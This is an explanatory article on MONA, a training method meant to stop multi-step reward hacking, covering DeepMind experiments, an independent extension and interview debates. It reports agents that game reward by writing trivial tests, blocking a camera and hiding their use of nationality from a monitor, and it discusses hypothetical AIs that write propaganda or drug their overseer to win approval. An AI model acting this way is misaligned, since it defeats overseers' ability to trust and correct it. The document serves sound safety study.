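In a 2025 interview, Filan asked David Lindner, a member of the team, why MONA didn't also lead to trivial tests, since ten copies of a correct test are all correct. Lindner thought the grader probably favored thorough tests a little, even though it was instructed to judge only correctness. The team had not tried a grader that ignored everything else. If the grader in the example gave both sets of tests 0.095, MONA would not favor either, and which set the model wrote would depend on its initial habits.

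Lindner considered this grader a fair stand-in for a person, who might not recognize the trick but would find ten identical tests odd. The same grader did not prevent hacking under ordinary training, so the difference between the two agents came from MONA. But the experiment doesn't show that MONA would work with an overseer who saw nothing wrong with the first step.

### Blocking the camera

In a second experiment, a model reviewed simulated loan applications. Ordinary training taught it to use the applicants' nationality without a monitor noticing, while training with MONA did not.

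The third experiment used a toy grid world of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver one box. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then deliver both. If delivering one box takes 5 moves and the trick takes 15, delivering one box earns $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$ and the trick earns $2 - 0.15 = 1.85$.

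Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact figures from the team's released data. After ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time. After training with MONA and ideal approval, it never hacked the reward and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

MONA also worked when the agent started out always blocking the camera. During training, the agent unlearned the trick and delivered a single box. This is evidence that MONA removes the incentive to hack, and doesn't just keep an agent from discovering how.

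The approval was ideal, however, because the researchers knew the right solution and used it to calculate how much each move helped. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent completed the task less reliably. Letting it optimize several moves ahead made up for this, but when it looked too far ahead, it began to block the camera. The researchers could find a good number of moves in between because they could see when the agent was cheating.

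### Approval based on outcomes

The hacking can return if the overseer checks an estimate against what actually happens, even though such a check seems sensible. Suppose that, in the programming task, the overseer has a fixed copy of the model write a program for each set of tests and uses the program's score as approval for the tests. With the numbers in the table, the trivial tests now get an approval of 1.00 and the thorough ones get 0.70. The agent still optimizes a single step, but the reward for that step now includes the reward from the later one.

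Farquhar and colleagues observed this in the loan experiment. When they had a fixed model complete each case and used the result as approval, the agent again learned to exploit nationality. If an overseer went further and calculated approval from the final rewards of the agent's own completed attempts, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

Very good forecasts can cause the same problem. An overseer might consult a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen. Traders who spot a trick will bet that the agent will earn a high reward, but they don't need to reveal the trick, so the overseer sees only that a high reward is predicted and approves.

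Filan pointed out that partial understanding can therefore be worse than none. An overseer who foresees an odd action's good result but not the bad means behind it may approve the action. One who foresees neither has no reason to approve it, and one who foresees both can reject it. Lindner thought partial understanding of this kind was unlikely when people simply think an action through, because he found it hard to imagine someone predicting the result so well without seeing how it would come about.

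Filan replied that an AI might set up a company or another program and tell it to pursue some target. An overseer could correctly expect it to reach the target without knowing how it would do so. Lindner agreed that designers would have to avoid approving of such actions and said the team had no general answer. The example also matters for amplification, because an assistant that forecasts results without explaining them could make an overseer easier to fool.

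### A learned overseer

Heath, an independent researcher, tested the camera task with approval from a model that had to learn what to approve. He trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves, one to predict whether the agent would behave as intended and the other to predict whether it would hack. He used the difference between their predictions as the approval signal.

In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. The rest of the time, it mostly failed at the task. Heath acknowledges that the lack of hacking may not mean much, since an agent that can't do the task has little chance to cheat.

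The agent also had very little training. The best run lasted 1,536 steps and none lasted more than 3,072, while the original experiment used about a million. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back. Heath ran most versions only once, and tested all of them in small gridworlds of this kind.

This overseer would also be difficult to use elsewhere, because someone has to label examples of hacking to train the second classifier, and MONA is supposed to help when people can't recognize hacking.

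### Errors within a single step

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program with a ready-made answer for each of its own tests. Such a program can pass even thorough tests without solving the problem, and writing it requires no plan across steps. The penalty for long code outweighed the reward for doing this. MONA would not have prevented the misleading answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment either, because each answer was a single step.

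Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable damage. They may not know how small that is for a system much more capable than people. Farquhar and colleagues suggest combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge single steps better, such as amplification and debate.

In the comments on the blog post, a reader worried that an agent trained on approval would learn actions that look good but accomplish nothing. A member of the team replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve when the agent clicks on "Menu" by mistake. But the overseer can see what has happened so far, and should next approve of going back and then of clicking on "Book". The agent would waste some clicks but still get the table. This answer is reasonable for tasks where mistakes are visible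 and easy to undo. It is less reassuring for a city plan, where the first mistake may be digging a tunnel, which is hard to undo.

### Good plans that nobody foresees

Like Christiano's approval-directed agents, an agent trained with MONA will miss brilliant plans that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move baffled top players and looked like a blunder, but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it, because human overseers could not have foreseen its value. In Go, missing such a move would be a pure loss, since the rules determine who wins. Where the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring plan that the overseer can't understand could be either a discovery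 or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated the drawback. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played the move, but when he returned he thought hard about it instead of dismissing it. Commentators also seemed to see some point in it. Strong players might have approved of the move even though they would not have played it. Filan added that people could often understand other surprising AI moves by looking about ten moves ahead.

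Lindner made a similar point about research. He sometimes reads a student's proposal and sees at once that it is worth pursuing, though he would never have thought of it himself. He expected that an agent trained on such judgments could become a much better researcher than he is.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a modest version of this. If the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would earn from that point on, the trained agent will earn at least as much as the expert. The theorem doesn't establish how much more. Filan proposed measuring this by training a Go program on the judgment of a strong amateur and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea but said it was probably not the right project for DeepMind at the time.

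### Ngo's doubt about myopic training

AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an agent trained one step at a time may still think many steps ahead. Christiano had similarly warned in 2014 that a program selected for earning approval might pursue some goal of its own. Farquhar and colleagues consider Ngo's concern reasonable. Such an agent might use a single step to commit its later selves to its own goal, although MONA would not reward it for doing so.

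Ngo also questioned whether approval avoids long-term reward hacking, since people approve of an action by imagining where it leads. In his example, as Filan retold it, an AI has to write a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and approves because it will sell well, without realizing that it will be propaganda in favor of AI. The AI then gets approval for the first step of a plan that the overseer would reject if they understood it.

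Lindner agreed that an agent following such a plan could earn full approval, but thought training was unlikely to produce such an agent. Training improves an agent gradually, and an agent that isn't already planning to deceive its overseer gets no extra approval by starting to.

Filan answered that small improvements could sometimes lead there. He imagined an AI that makes chemicals and discovers one that would make its overseer slightly light-headed and inclined to approve of things. If the overseer foresees that they will approve of the chemical, and carelessly takes this as a reason to approve now, training will push the AI toward stronger versions. Lindner accepted the example but thought the overseer was at fault for counting a corrupted future opinion as present approval.

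MONA has a real but limited advantage over ordinary training, because a trick's first step has to look good to the overseer in advance, even if the trick would work. How much protection this gives depends on how often the setup for a trick looks as good as honest work. Experiments in which researchers design the trick themselves can't show how often that happens.

### When to use it

Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA. They thought the loss in performance was not worthwhile, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They recommended better monitoring first and expected this advice to change as systems became more capable.

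They also warned developers not to train an agent against its monitor with ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent might learn to escape detection instead of behaving better. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. Developers might need MONA sooner if they couldn't tolerate even a few hidden failures and didn't trust their monitor to catch them all.

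Commenting on Farquhar and colleagues' post, a reader asked for tests on tasks that the researchers had not chosen for being easy to hack. A team member replied that the team had first tried more realistic settings but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. The team member expected this to be easier by then, but the core team had moved on to other work and hoped others would run the tests.
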